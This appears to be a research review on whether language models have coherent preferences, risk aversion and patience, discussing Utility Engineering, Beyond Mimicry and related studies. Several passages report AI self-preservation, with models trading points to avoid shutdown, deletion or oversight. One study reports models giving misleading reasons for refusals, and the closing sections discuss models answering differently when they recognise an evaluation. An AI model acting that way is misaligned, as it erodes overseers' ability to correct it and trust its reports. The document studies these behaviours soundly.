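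The researchers told each model to be future-oriented in some runs and present-oriented in others. They converted its answers into a discount factor, the share of its value that the later payment keeps over the extra three weeks. The factor could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so the two instructions could produce a difference of at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek's reasoning model and Grok 3 mini, which also has reasoning training, came close to that. Some models, including GPT-4o, had a lower discount factor when told to be future-oriented than when told to be present-oriented.

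The result is more convincing because the study also included a model without a reasoning mode from each developer. DeepSeek's chat model didn't come close to the maximum, and the full-size Grok 3 gave the same answer in every trial. But Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini also differ in size. The division between the groups may also be less clear than it looks, because the two Qwen3 models belong to a family with a thinking mode, although the researchers list no reasoning ability for them.

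This result shows that models follow instructions, waiting when told to be future-oriented and taking the money when told to be present-oriented. We can't tell from this what a model would do without an instruction. The two reasoning models also waited more readily when cast as a finance minister and less readily in a disaster, but the imaginary chooser's country made no clear difference.

The models' explanations give mixed support to the interest-rate account. The researchers report that only Grok explicitly used an interest or discount rate to justify its answer. It chose to wait from the second question, where the sooner payment is 19 cents, though its formula discounted the four-week payment over three weeks. Gemini cited the earning power of money but waited only once the sooner payment had fallen to 15 cents, a demand for a 33% return in three weeks that no ordinary interest rate would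 justify. DeepSeek attributed its answer to typical human behaviour, and that answer moved from the seventh question to the fifth when the researchers asked again.

The study also concludes that the two successful models treat themselves as future-oriented, because they tended to wait when a prompt told them to act as an AI. But the list is too coarse for waiting to show much patience. Three weeks' interest on 19 cents at 5% a year is about a twentieth of a cent, so a model applying that rate would wait from the second question onwards, as would a model with a discount rate of 80% a year.

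## Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

More capable models rank outcomes more consistently than weaker ones, and a single utility scale predicts most of their choices between pairs of outcomes. How strongly they prefer one option to another is less stable, because it depends on the order of the options, the wording of the question and which other options are available. Coherence also doesn't imply risk neutrality, since a chooser with perfectly coherent preferences can still give up a lot to avoid a gamble.

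### Five hundred outcomes on one scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that real preferences emerge as models grow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which they preferred. A model can't answer consistently just by choosing the higher expected value, because that rule can't rank a kayak against a fall in poverty.

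For each pair of outcomes, the model had to reply with "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. If a model picked the kayak in 16 of the 20 answers, they recorded an 80% preference for it. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they tested only about 9,000, concentrating on outcomes that looked close in value or had appeared in few comparisons.

They then placed all the outcomes on one scale. Each outcome x has an average value, μ(x), and a variance, σ²(x), which describes how much its value fluctuates from one answer to the next. The formula predicts how often the model will choose x over y:

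P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability. It gives 50% for 0 and 84% for 1. Suppose the kayak has an average value of 0.8, a coffee mug has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference is 0.8 and the denominator is 1, so the formula predicts that the model will choose the kayak 79% of the time. If the model actually chose the kayak 95% of the time, moving the two averages further apart would improve the fit for this pair. But the kayak also appears in other pairs, and changing its average would change those predictions too. The fitting procedure adjusts all the averages and variances until the predictions match all the answers as closely as possible.

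No such scale can fit a model whose choices contradict each other, so the quality of the fit measures coherence. Mazeika and colleagues report in the conference version of their paper that GPT-4o's scale correctly predicted its usual choice for 92.0% of the pairs they had left out of the fitting. The figure for a program that answered at random was 50.3%.

The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Cycles became much rarer as models became more capable, and the researchers report a rate below 1% for the largest models. GPT-4o's rate may be higher, because the conference version gives its logarithm as −1.61, which is about 2.5% if the logarithm is base 10. On the same assumption, the random program's rate was about 33%.

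"Scale" in these results mostly means capability. Coherence, measured by how well a utility scale fitted a model's preferences, had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The models came from several generations, and most or all were finished chat models, so better post-training could explain some of the improvement in coherence.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to predict an outcome's utility while the model processed that outcome alone. The probe did little better than chance on the smallest model but almost as well as the fitted scale on the largest. This suggests that the large model represents how good an outcome is even without being asked to compare it with another. It doesn't show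 that the model uses this representation to choose, because a large model represents many things about a sentence, including how pleasant the news sounds.

### Lotteries with and without stated odds

A consistent ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how a model values a gamble between them. Expected utility requires the value of a lottery L to be the weighted average of its outcomes' values:

U(L) = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + …

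Mazeika and colleagues tested this with lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They measured the value of each lottery from the model's choices, then compared it with the average of the values they had measured for its outcomes. The method does not guarantee that the two will match. The gap between them was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87.

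Some of that improvement may come from steadier answers. Erratic answers add errors to the measured values of both the lottery and its outcomes, and these errors widen the gap even if the model's underlying preferences follow expected utility.

A model could also pass this test by putting the stated probabilities into a formula, so Mazeika and colleagues used events whose probabilities the model had to work out itself. For example, they compared the value a model placed on a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 with the average value it placed on wins by individual Democratic candidates. The gap again shrank in more capable models, but the correlation was weaker (−0.68). They argue that this goes beyond "plug-and-chug" calculation because the model has to combine its beliefs about the world with its values.

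The argument is reasonable, but the election example is an easy test. If a model valued wins by three candidates at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, any set of probabilities would give an average between 0.9 and 1.1. A model that just rated the party would give a value close to that average without estimating any candidate's chances. Events whose possible outcomes differ greatly in value would be a harder test.

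Two further experiments tested whether the utilities affect other answers. In one, the researchers described situations and their possible results, such as Bob working hard for a promotion and then either getting it or burning out. In more capable models, the value given to a situation more closely matched the value of its likely results. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

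In the other experiment, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest measured utility just over 60% of the time, so their measured utilities are clearly linked to their answers but don't fully explain them.

### Expected utility without risk neutrality

A model can pass the lottery test and still be risk averse. For example, suppose a chooser values an amount of money at its natural logarithm and faces an even chance of 10 or 40 dollars. The outcomes are worth ln 10 (about 2.30) and ln 40 (about 3.69), which average to ln 20 (about 3.00). This chooser follows expected utility exactly, but its certainty equivalent is 20 dollars, while the gamble's expected value is 25. The risk premium is therefore 5 dollars, or 20% of the expected value.

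When Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of a good, such as lives saved or years of healthy life, the logarithmic curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b often fitted the model's utilities very well. They dropped goods for which it fitted badly. If GPT-4o applied such a curve to gambles, it would value an even chance of 10 or 40 years of healthy life the same as 20 years for certain.

However, the researchers estimated these curves from choices between sure outcomes. The fitted scale reflects how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. That reliability may depend on the ratio between the two quantities, in which case the curve would look logarithmic even if the model valued gambles at their average outcome. Offering GPT-4o a choice between a sure 22 years and the gamble would distinguish these possibilities, because a logarithmic chooser would take the 22 years and a risk-neutral one would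 gamble.

The newest models clearly don't value tokens logarithmically. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a model that did, and had no other tokens, would choose any guaranteed positive sum over a gamble with a 50% chance of nothing. For GPT-5.6, an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing was worth about 9.5 tokens for certain. A model can therefore become more coherent without becoming less risk averse, and evidence for one trend isn't evidence for the other.

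### Steady rankings and unsteady strength

Buchanan and Foster tested coherence more narrowly, using the single-letter investment choices that showed all twelve of their models to be risk averse. Every model favoured an investment with both a higher return and a lower spread.

The table covers the three pairs of models that differ in size. The first score is the share of sets of three investments that a model ranked without a cycle. The second measures how evenly it split its choices between two identical investments, with 0 meaning it always picked the same letter. The third measures whether the odds between two investments stayed the same after the researchers added a third that was clearly worse than both. A perfect score is 1 on all three.

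| Model | No cycles | Identical investments | Worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |

Preference cycles were rare in almost every model, and the larger model in each pair had no more of them than the smaller one. The lowest score among the twelve models was 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. But in every pair, the irrelevant third option changed the larger model's odds more than the smaller model's, which looks like a loss of coherence.

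Part of that loss arises because the score measures a change in the odds, and the same change in an investment's value moves the odds further for the larger Llama and Qwen models, which choose more firmly. Dividing the shift by each model's sensitivity to expected return roughly corrects for this. After this correction, the third option had about the same effect as changing the expected return by 4 percentage points for the smaller Llama model and 3 for the larger, about 2.5 for both Qwen models, 2 for GPT-4o mini and 4.5 for GPT-4o. Size has no consistent effect on this measure.

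Rewording the question greatly reduced the smaller Llama model's measured risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster's usual prompt describes the investments in full sentences. When they used a compact, table-like format instead, the model's estimated β, which measures risk aversion, fell from 0.009 to 0.00015. The extra return required for the model to accept a standard deviation of 20% instead of 10% fell from about 3.1 percentage points to almost nothing.

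The larger Llama model was much steadier, needing between 1.0 and 1.6 extra points under all three wordings. Among the Qwen models, though, the larger one's β varied more, so larger models aren't consistently steadier. The Llama results also weaken the earlier comparison of risk aversion by size, because the smaller model was more risk averse than the larger one with the usual wording but less risk averse with the compact wording.

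Buchanan and Foster found that letting four small models reason before answering increased the effect of an option's position on the final answer in all four, even after allowing for firmer choices. Risk aversion fell in two of the models and rose in the other two.

Coherence doesn't require a large model, either. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to be almost risk neutral, with an objective that also penalised dependence on option order or irrelevant alternatives. Its score rose from 0.836 to 0.994 for identical investments and from 0.920 to 0.948 for the third option. An earlier version, trained mainly to match the utility function, learned that function just as precisely but scored only 0.355 for the third option. A model can therefore learn a precise attitude to risk while its choices still depend on irrelevant alternatives.

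### What averaging over option order does

Both studies average over the two orders of the options before they look for cycles. If a model always answers "A", whichever outcome "A" stands for, the average is 50%, which counts as indifference on the utility scale. Critics object that averaging hides how often a simple habit overrides the model's preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that models express indifference by always choosing the same letter when they have to choose. For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between 3,000 dollars and a car, but it chose 10,000 dollars over the car, and the car over 1,000 dollars, whichever option came first. They also show that, across a wide range of models, averaging over the two orders makes the fitted scale better at predicting choices that weren't used to fit it.

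The example shows that order matters most when two options are close in value. Buchanan and Foster found the same in seven open models. Order decided none of the choices when one investment was better on both return and risk, 14% when the model had to trade one against the other, and 42% when the two investments were about equal in value by their formula.

But this doesn't establish indifference, because a model with a constant lean towards "A" would behave the same way. The lean would decide the answer only when it was stronger than the model's preference. Averaging would improve the predictions in that case too. For Qwen3 14B, Buchanan and Foster's estimates imply that being listed first is worth about two percentage points of expected return, so the model would usually pick the first investment even if it preferred the other by one point.

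Averaging over both orders corrects for this kind of lean fairly well. In the Qwen3 example, the model would choose the better investment about 65% of the time without the lean, and the average would be about 60%. The average correctly shows which investment the model prefers but slightly understates how strongly it prefers it.

Averaging over both orders works less well if the model has no settled way to compare the two options. A chooser that likes money and is truly indifferent between 3,000 dollars and a car should take 3,100 dollars over the car. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at 3,100 or 3,500 dollars, it would either have a lean or be unable to compare the options. Mazeika and colleagues' definition of coherence requires a preference or indifference between every two outcomes, so an inability to compare is a failure of coherence, but averaging would record it as indifference.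 The sums in their example are too far apart to show whether GPT-4o would answer this way.

Order effects matter beyond questionnaires because organisations increasingly use models to help compare candidates for jobs and university places, as Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) note in *Fragile Preferences*. They add that earlier work had not systematically linked these effects to underlying preferences.

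### Exchange rates and the wording of the question

Critics have found a more serious problem with the numbers that Mazeika and colleagues derive from their utility scales. One widely discussed result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers showed the model pairs of "observations about the state of the world", such as a number of people in one country being saved from a terminal illness, and asked which implied state it preferred, rather than asking it to decide who lives. A model could read this as a question about which piece of news is better.

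One critic reran the published code with options that stated what happened to both groups, making it clear that saving one meant losing the other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The lead author replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities should differ, and that the original results were robust to several other changes in phrasing. But the lead author also accepted that the models have no single utility function, and added that letting them reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one.

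The logarithmic curve makes these ratios especially sensitive to small changes in utility. If two groups have the same a but their values of b differ by g, the exchange rate between them is e^(g/a). With a = 0.5, a gap of 1.15 gives a ratio of about ten to one, and half that gap gives about three to one. A modest effect of wording on the utilities can therefore greatly change the apparent value of a life, which is a reason to trust the rankings more than the ratios.

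Critics also argued that choosing a painting to save in a questionnaire isn't the same as acting in a fire. The lead author answered that a language model's free-form responses are its actions. That is true of a model giving advice, but a model can presumably distinguish a short hypothetical question from a long task with real consequences, and might choose differently in the two cases. The same doubt applies to nearly all the experiments on risk and patience.

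### Whose preferences?

A consistent set of answers may also belong to a role the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues asked a model to answer as various American politicians and measured a utility scale for each. The scales for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. One model can evidently produce several sets of preferences, and the set it shows without such instructions may be that of its default assistant character.

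More capable models also have more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because their training text overlaps. If so, the models have learned shared values from what people write. Those values could still guide the models' choices, so learning them from human text doesn't make them less coherent.

A model's preferences can be coherent and still be bad. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes testing models for consistency because such tests need no correct answers or human feedback, but it warns that a model could satisfy every axiom of expected utility with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

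### Trade-offs that affect the model itself

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested whether models have coherent preferences about their own situation. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five scenarios, choosing 3 also brought a penalty: less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers varied the strength of each penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and asked 50 times at each level.

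The researchers classed only five of the 48 combinations of model and scenario as showing coherent trade-offs. In one of these, the model's choices changed gradually as the penalty grew, and in the other four they switched sharply. Another 17 combinations showed a weak trade-off and 26 showed none. The researchers conclude that current models lack unified preferences.

That conclusion is too strong, because a model can have coherent preferences without showing a trade-off. The prompt instructed the models to maximise points, and a model that always chose 3 would be following that instruction perfectly. Claude Opus 4.1 ignored most of the penalties but gave up a point at any level of deletion above zero. Coherent preferences that put some weight on points and much more on avoiding deletion would produce the same choices.

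The "weak" class is also misleading. GPT-4o's choices varied by 90 percentage points across levels of capability restriction, but the researchers classed this as weak because the change didn't go in the same direction at every step. Chance alone can cause such reversals. If a model's true rates at two neighbouring levels were 50% and 55%, samples of 50 answers at each level would put them in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time.

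The results don't show a steady trend across generations. Gemini 1.5 Pro's responses were statistically significant in none of the six scenarios, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's were significant in all six. But GPT-4o's were also significant in all six, and the newer GPT-5's in only four.

A model might avoid deletion only because doing so lets it earn more points in later rounds. To test this, the researchers told the models that the current round was the last, which should remove that incentive. They report that the changes didn't fit this explanation, but they collected only ten answers at each level. Varying the number of points would test coherence more directly. The models never had to give up more than a point or two to avoid a penalty, so the experiment can't show whether a model that gives up one point to avoid shutdown would also give up a hundred.

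## Is risk neutrality a rule that models have learned to apply?

Risk neutrality is probably a learned rule for gambles with stated odds and payoffs. Most newer models calculate the expected value and choose the option where it is highest, while older models often calculated it and then chose a different option. It is less clear how newer models would choose when the choice doesn't look like a gamble. This matters because a rule that they applied to every kind of choice would be hard to distinguish from a preference.

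### Recalling, calculating and acting on the result

Saying that a model has "learned a rule" may mean that it recalls the right answer. Textbooks discuss the famous gambles at length, so a model could recognise one and repeat the solution. If so, its answers should get worse when the numbers change, whereas a risk-neutral chooser would do just as well on new gambles. The newest models pass this test. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* used gambles that resemble the classics without copying them, to make memorised answers less useful, and the reasoning models still followed expected value. On all sixteen of Mikaelson and colleagues' baseline dollar gambles, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash gambled as soon as the sure amount fell one step below the expected value. Recall may better explain why several older models gave the well-known human answer to the puzzle about gains and losses in all 100 runs.

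Others may mean that the model can now calculate expected value. In that case, older models were already choosing by expected value but miscalculated it. Their replies should contain wrong expected values or none, they should overvalue some gambles and undervalue others, and giving them the expected value in the prompt should correct their choices. A risk-averse model would still accept a sure amount below the expected value after seeing the correct figure.

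The claim may also be about how a model uses expected values once it has calculated them. An old and a new model could both work out that a gamble is worth 45 on average and the sure option 34, with only the new one choosing on that basis alone. A model that chooses this way should ignore anything not included in those numbers, unlike a chooser with preferences over the outcomes themselves.

### What the models wrote

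Mikaelson and colleagues tried to separate ability from disposition by examining what models wrote alongside their choices. They tested seven pairs of older and newer models in the thirteen realistic scenarios and in a version of the token game where tokens stood for money. They collected all 13,538 choices that went against expected value, plus a sample of those that followed it.

Two language models from outside the seven families, Qwen3.7-Max and Inkling, then classified each reply. These judges received the question, the reply, the choice and the expected values, but not the name of the model that wrote the reply. A third model helped settle disagreements. The researchers kept a category only if the first two judges agreed substantially, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.61 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

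When models chose the option with the lower expected value, most of them, old and new, stated an expected value at least 93% of the time. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 Sol (62%), GPT-4o (52%) and Llama 3.3 (31%). Miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's choices against expected value, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%. So most of the older models could calculate expected value and chose the other option anyway. Llama 3.3 is the only older model for which inability might still be the main explanation, because most of its replies in these cases contained no figure to check.

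When the older models chose against expected value, the scenario was usually the reason. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 all did this because of the scenario in a larger share of their choices than their successors did. When the newer models followed expected value, they were also more likely not to engage with the scenario at all. This was true in all seven families, and the change was largest for GPT.

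| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All replies that stated an expected value | 54% | 94% |
| Replies that stated one but chose against it, as a share of choices against it | 52% | 62% |
| Replies that ignored the scenario, as a share of choices that followed expected value | 35% | 93% |

GPT-4o stated the expected value about as often when it chose against it as it did overall. Stating the figure seems to have had little to do with whether the model acted on it, which is strong evidence against the idea that it simply couldn't calculate. But GPT-5.6 Sol stated an expected value far more often than GPT-4o, so the GPT family may have become more inclined to calculate as well as more inclined to follow the result. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that the increase in consistency wasn't caused by models learning to compute expected value. That holds for the ability to compute it, but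 computing it more often may still explain part of the increase for GPT.

A model can ignore the scenario without being risk neutral. When GLM-5.2 followed expected value, it engaged with the scenario less often than its predecessor did, yet it chose against expected value more often.

In 82 replies, the model worked out a quantity that suited the problem better than a simple average of the numbers in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, allowed for ten years of compounding instead of averaging the annual returns. Of the 82 replies, 74 came from the pension-fund scenario, 73 came from newer models, and 53 ended with the option that had the higher expected value. A model that first works out which quantity matters is closer to having a preference over outcomes than one that averages whatever numbers it sees, but these replies are a tiny share of the total.

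The analysis depends on the models' explanations, which Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect the real causes of the choices. Some newer models also reason before they write the visible reply, so a consideration missing from the reply may still have affected the choice. A model that wrote less would also mention the scenario less often. The researchers don't report whether models that mentioned the scenario then deliberately set it aside, because the judges agreed too little on this (kappa 0.22).

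The choices themselves support the same reading, though. In four of the seven families, the scenarios almost stopped shifting the newer model's switching point, whatever the model wrote. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, GPT-5 nano took at least 98% of the gambles that were better on average and at most 0.5% of the worse ones, across four versions of the task. When the averages were equal, it took between 0% and 44% of the gambles, depending on the version. The 0% came from a version in which every gamble could lead to a gain or a loss. The model seems to choose by expected value when the options differ in it, and other features of the task seem to settle ties. A model with a mild but steady dislike of risk should have avoided the gamble on nearly all ties in every version.

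### What arithmetic training does on its own

If being able to calculate didn't make the older models act on the result, training a model only on arithmetic shouldn't make it risk neutral. *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) describes such a model. It had about 10 million parameters and was trained only on a million equations such as 0.39 × 10 − 0.63 × 6 = 0.12, with no text or data on human choices.

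The researchers rewrote choice problems from human experiments as unfinished equations, gave them to the model and recorded its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent its input. They then fitted a regression to predict people's choices from the embeddings. On about 13,000 risky choice problems, the regression explained 71% of the variation in people's choices. Prospect theory, the standard psychological account of risky choice, explained 52%. The difference in expected value between the options explained 32%, and embeddings from an untrained copy of the model explained 21%.

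The embeddings also had some human-like distortions. For instance, the model represented middling probabilities as more alike than extreme ones, and large sums as closer together than small ones. These distortions were stronger when the training equations used realistic numbers (many small sums and many probabilities near 0 or 1) than when they used evenly spread numbers.

The regression was fitted to human choices and found the parts of the arithmetic-trained model's embeddings that predicted them. The model itself made no choices, so the result doesn't show that arithmetic training makes a model choose as people do. A model can contain information that predicts human choices without using it to choose, as Zhu and colleagues' test of Llama 3 70B shows. A regression on that model's embeddings of the written problems explained 66% of the variation in the same human choices, while the model's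 own choices explained only 14%.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether arithmetic training produces risk aversion or risk neutrality. It does suggest that some human-like departures from expected value could come from how a system represents numbers, without any dislike of risk. The specialised maths version of Qwen2.5, which did choose close to expected value, had also learned to answer questions with the result of a calculation, and that habit may matter more than the arithmetic itself.

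Zhu and colleagues' results on patience are even harder to apply to a model's own preferences, because the researchers themselves put the discount factor into the equations. They meant a delayed sum to lose 15% of its value in a year, but their daily factor of 0.99 removes 97%. Rounding to two decimal places probably caused the mismatch.

### Steady choices that go against expected value

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models have become steadier because they calculate. If so, models should be less steady in scenarios where they depart from expected value. They generally were, with an important exception.

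The exception is scenarios with a stated disaster threshold, where a low outcome causes the authorities to close a bridge or seize a bank, for example. In other scenarios, a low outcome is just a smaller number, such as fewer trips or less revenue. With the original wording, models departed from expected value by similar amounts whether or not there was a threshold. Rewording moved the switching point by 15% to 24% of the distance between the two outcomes in scenarios without a threshold, but by only 1% to 6% in scenarios with one.

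The researchers tentatively suggest that a model's answers are stable when the scenario lets it apply one norm throughout. If a low outcome will close the bridge, "never risk closing the bridge" answers every version of the question. If the prompt mentions only fewer trips, the model has to choose each time between maximising the number of trips and being careful. In some plain scenarios, including one about farming policy, most of the instability came from adding a sentence telling the model that its goal was to maximise the quantity.

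A preference explains the threshold results at least as well as a rule does. Suppose a gamble gives an even chance of 20 or 80 units, the sure option gives 40, and the bridge closes if the total falls below 30. The gamble averages 50 units. But if closing the bridge is as bad as losing another 50, the low outcome is worth −30 and the gamble averages only 25, so even a risk-neutral chooser should take the sure 40. A model that just averaged the stated numbers would gamble, so choosing the sure option shows that the model gives weight to a consequence that the prompt states only in words.

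Making the disaster very unlikely would help to separate the two explanations. If the chance of closing the bridge were one in 10,000, a model that weighed the closure against the other outcomes would usually gamble, while a model following "never risk it" would still refuse. All the gambles in this study had even odds, so the results can't show whether the models would gamble or refuse in such a case. The comparison also used only three scenarios of each kind, so the finding needs repeating.

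### When a rule amounts to a preference

Some researchers would say that a model has a preference if it applies a rule consistently enough. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks. A model that reliably chooses the option with the higher expected value has a similar stable disposition. It also shouldn't matter that the model learned this from textbook problems. A professional poker player may have had to learn not to mind variance, but we would still call her risk neutral at the table.

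This seems right, but the qualification "at the table" matters. If she buys expensive insurance for her phone, her risk neutrality is a skill she uses at work rather than her general attitude to risk. For models, too, the useful question is how widely any risk neutrality applies.

Models can apply a rule they learned in training quite widely. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, taught six small models to minimise expected cost. In one example, supporting a student who didn't need help costs 100 and failing to support one who then drops out costs 1,000. The model should offer support if it thinks the chance of dropping out is at least 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 9%. Before the training, the models often acted against the probabilities they had just stated. Afterwards they did much better, and in many cases the improvement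 carried over to subjects and ways of describing the costs that weren't in the training. So a model that follows expected value on unfamiliar questions may still be applying a procedure it was taught.

The newest models' untrained risk neutrality has clearer limits. GPT-5.6 Sol became risk averse when the gamble was worth millions of dollars. Mikaelson and colleagues told nine models that their tokens would determine something further, such as extra computing power. Eight changed their choices in at least one case, nearly always towards caution. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the attitudes to risk they measured would persist when models deliberate or face other kinds of economic decision.

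### Do measured preferences affect what models do?

Even a preference that looks stable across many questions may have little influence on a model's work. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this on five unnamed frontier models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. They asked each model which it preferred in every pairing of 72 potential donation recipients, and separately asked it to rank 36 of them. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

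When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' recommendations correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with their own preferences. The models also refused more often when the question was about entities they ranked low. But asking which entity to support is very similar to asking which one the model prefers. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have invited the model's own opinion.

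The effect on work was much weaker. The researchers gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would lead to a donation to a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. One of the two that did better scored 88.9% for the least preferred entities and 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools such as web search, no model did significantly better for the entities it preferred, but the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect.

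Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may make them work well no matter who benefits. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations that produce consistent rankings but have little effect on anything else. An attitude to risk could be shallow in the same way. The study also found that models sometimes gave misleading reasons for refusing. Some said that answering would be cheating, although the pattern of refusals suggested that they refused because of the entity. This is another reason to be careful with the written explanations in the study of gambles.

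*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports a more sensitive test with seven models. The researchers first fitted a utility scale to each model's choices between outcomes, and these scales predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for a competition. The winning entry would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

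Blind judges preferred the work written for the high-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better, because when the researchers urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. When the promised outcome was plainly harmful, the work did get worse, and the judges preferred it to entries with no promised outcome only 40.5% of the time. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this may be a learned reaction to harmful requests, separate from the preferences in the utility scale.

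Other results are mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive it. But in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences inferred from standard questionnaires didn't consistently explain how models played strategic games. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* argues that earlier studies may have exaggerated the gap between answers and behaviour by using broad personality traits and poorly matched situations. Attitude to risk is also a broad trait, so someone who wants to predict how a model will handle a risky software update should probably ask it about risky software updates rather than about tokens.

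### A test without stated numbers

A model may also recognise an experiment and give the answer it expects the examiner to mark correct. This is easy in the token game, because the prompt states that the model is playing a choice game. Mikaelson and colleagues tried adding 31 different sentences to that prompt, including one that said a financial adviser would review the answer. At least four-fifths of the additions made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. This is some evidence that these models weren't relying on hints in the prompt about the desired answer, but they may have treated every version as the same textbook exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol's caution at ten million dollars is harder to explain this way, since an examiner who rewarded expected value would want the same answer at any stake.

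A better test would hide the gamble inside a task. For example, a model might have to repair a program that fails ten checks, with time for only one approach. It could patch the program, which would reliably fix about four of the failures, or rewrite a central part, which would fix all ten if it worked and none if it didn't. The prompt would give none of these figures, so the model would have to estimate them from the code and the records of earlier repairs.

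Researchers would need to know what probability the model assigned to success. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues estimate such probabilities by showing a model the evidence without any payoffs, asking for a probability five times and averaging the answers. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, combines a model's probabilities with its choices to infer the loss function it is minimising. In the repair task, a rewrite with a 60% chance of working would fix six failures on average, compared with four for the patch. Across many programs, a model that was risk neutral about the number of failures would choose the rewrite whenever it put the chance of success above 40%.

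The researchers would then present the same choices to the model as ordinary gambles with stated odds. If its risk neutrality depended on recognising a gamble, it would switch near 40% in the gambles but at a different point, or no consistent point, when repairing programs. If it departed from 40% in the repairs only because it hadn't done the calculation, asking it to write down its estimates before each repair should bring it back to about 40%. If it had a general preference, it would switch at about the same point in every version. This consistency is at least possible for strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the action as a bet, but the strongest models were largely unaffected by such wording.

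The model should also have to deal with the results, for example by continuing to work on a program with the remaining faults. *AI Revealed Preferences* used a similar approach, making twenty models perform the tasks they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work, and the more capable ones had stronger and more coherent preferences. Researchers could also vary the consequences of failure. If fewer than three repairs would leave a hospital without its booking system, a model that took those consequences into account should become more cautious, while one that maximised the number of repairs would not.

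Letting the model ask a question or propose another approach would also be sensible, because Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mind the Gap* that forcing a choice between two options mixes genuine preferences with other influences. Finally, the researchers could tell the model in half the runs that the repair was part of an evaluation. If its switching point moved towards 40% only in those runs, its risk neutrality in the published experiments might partly reflect what it had learned about tests.
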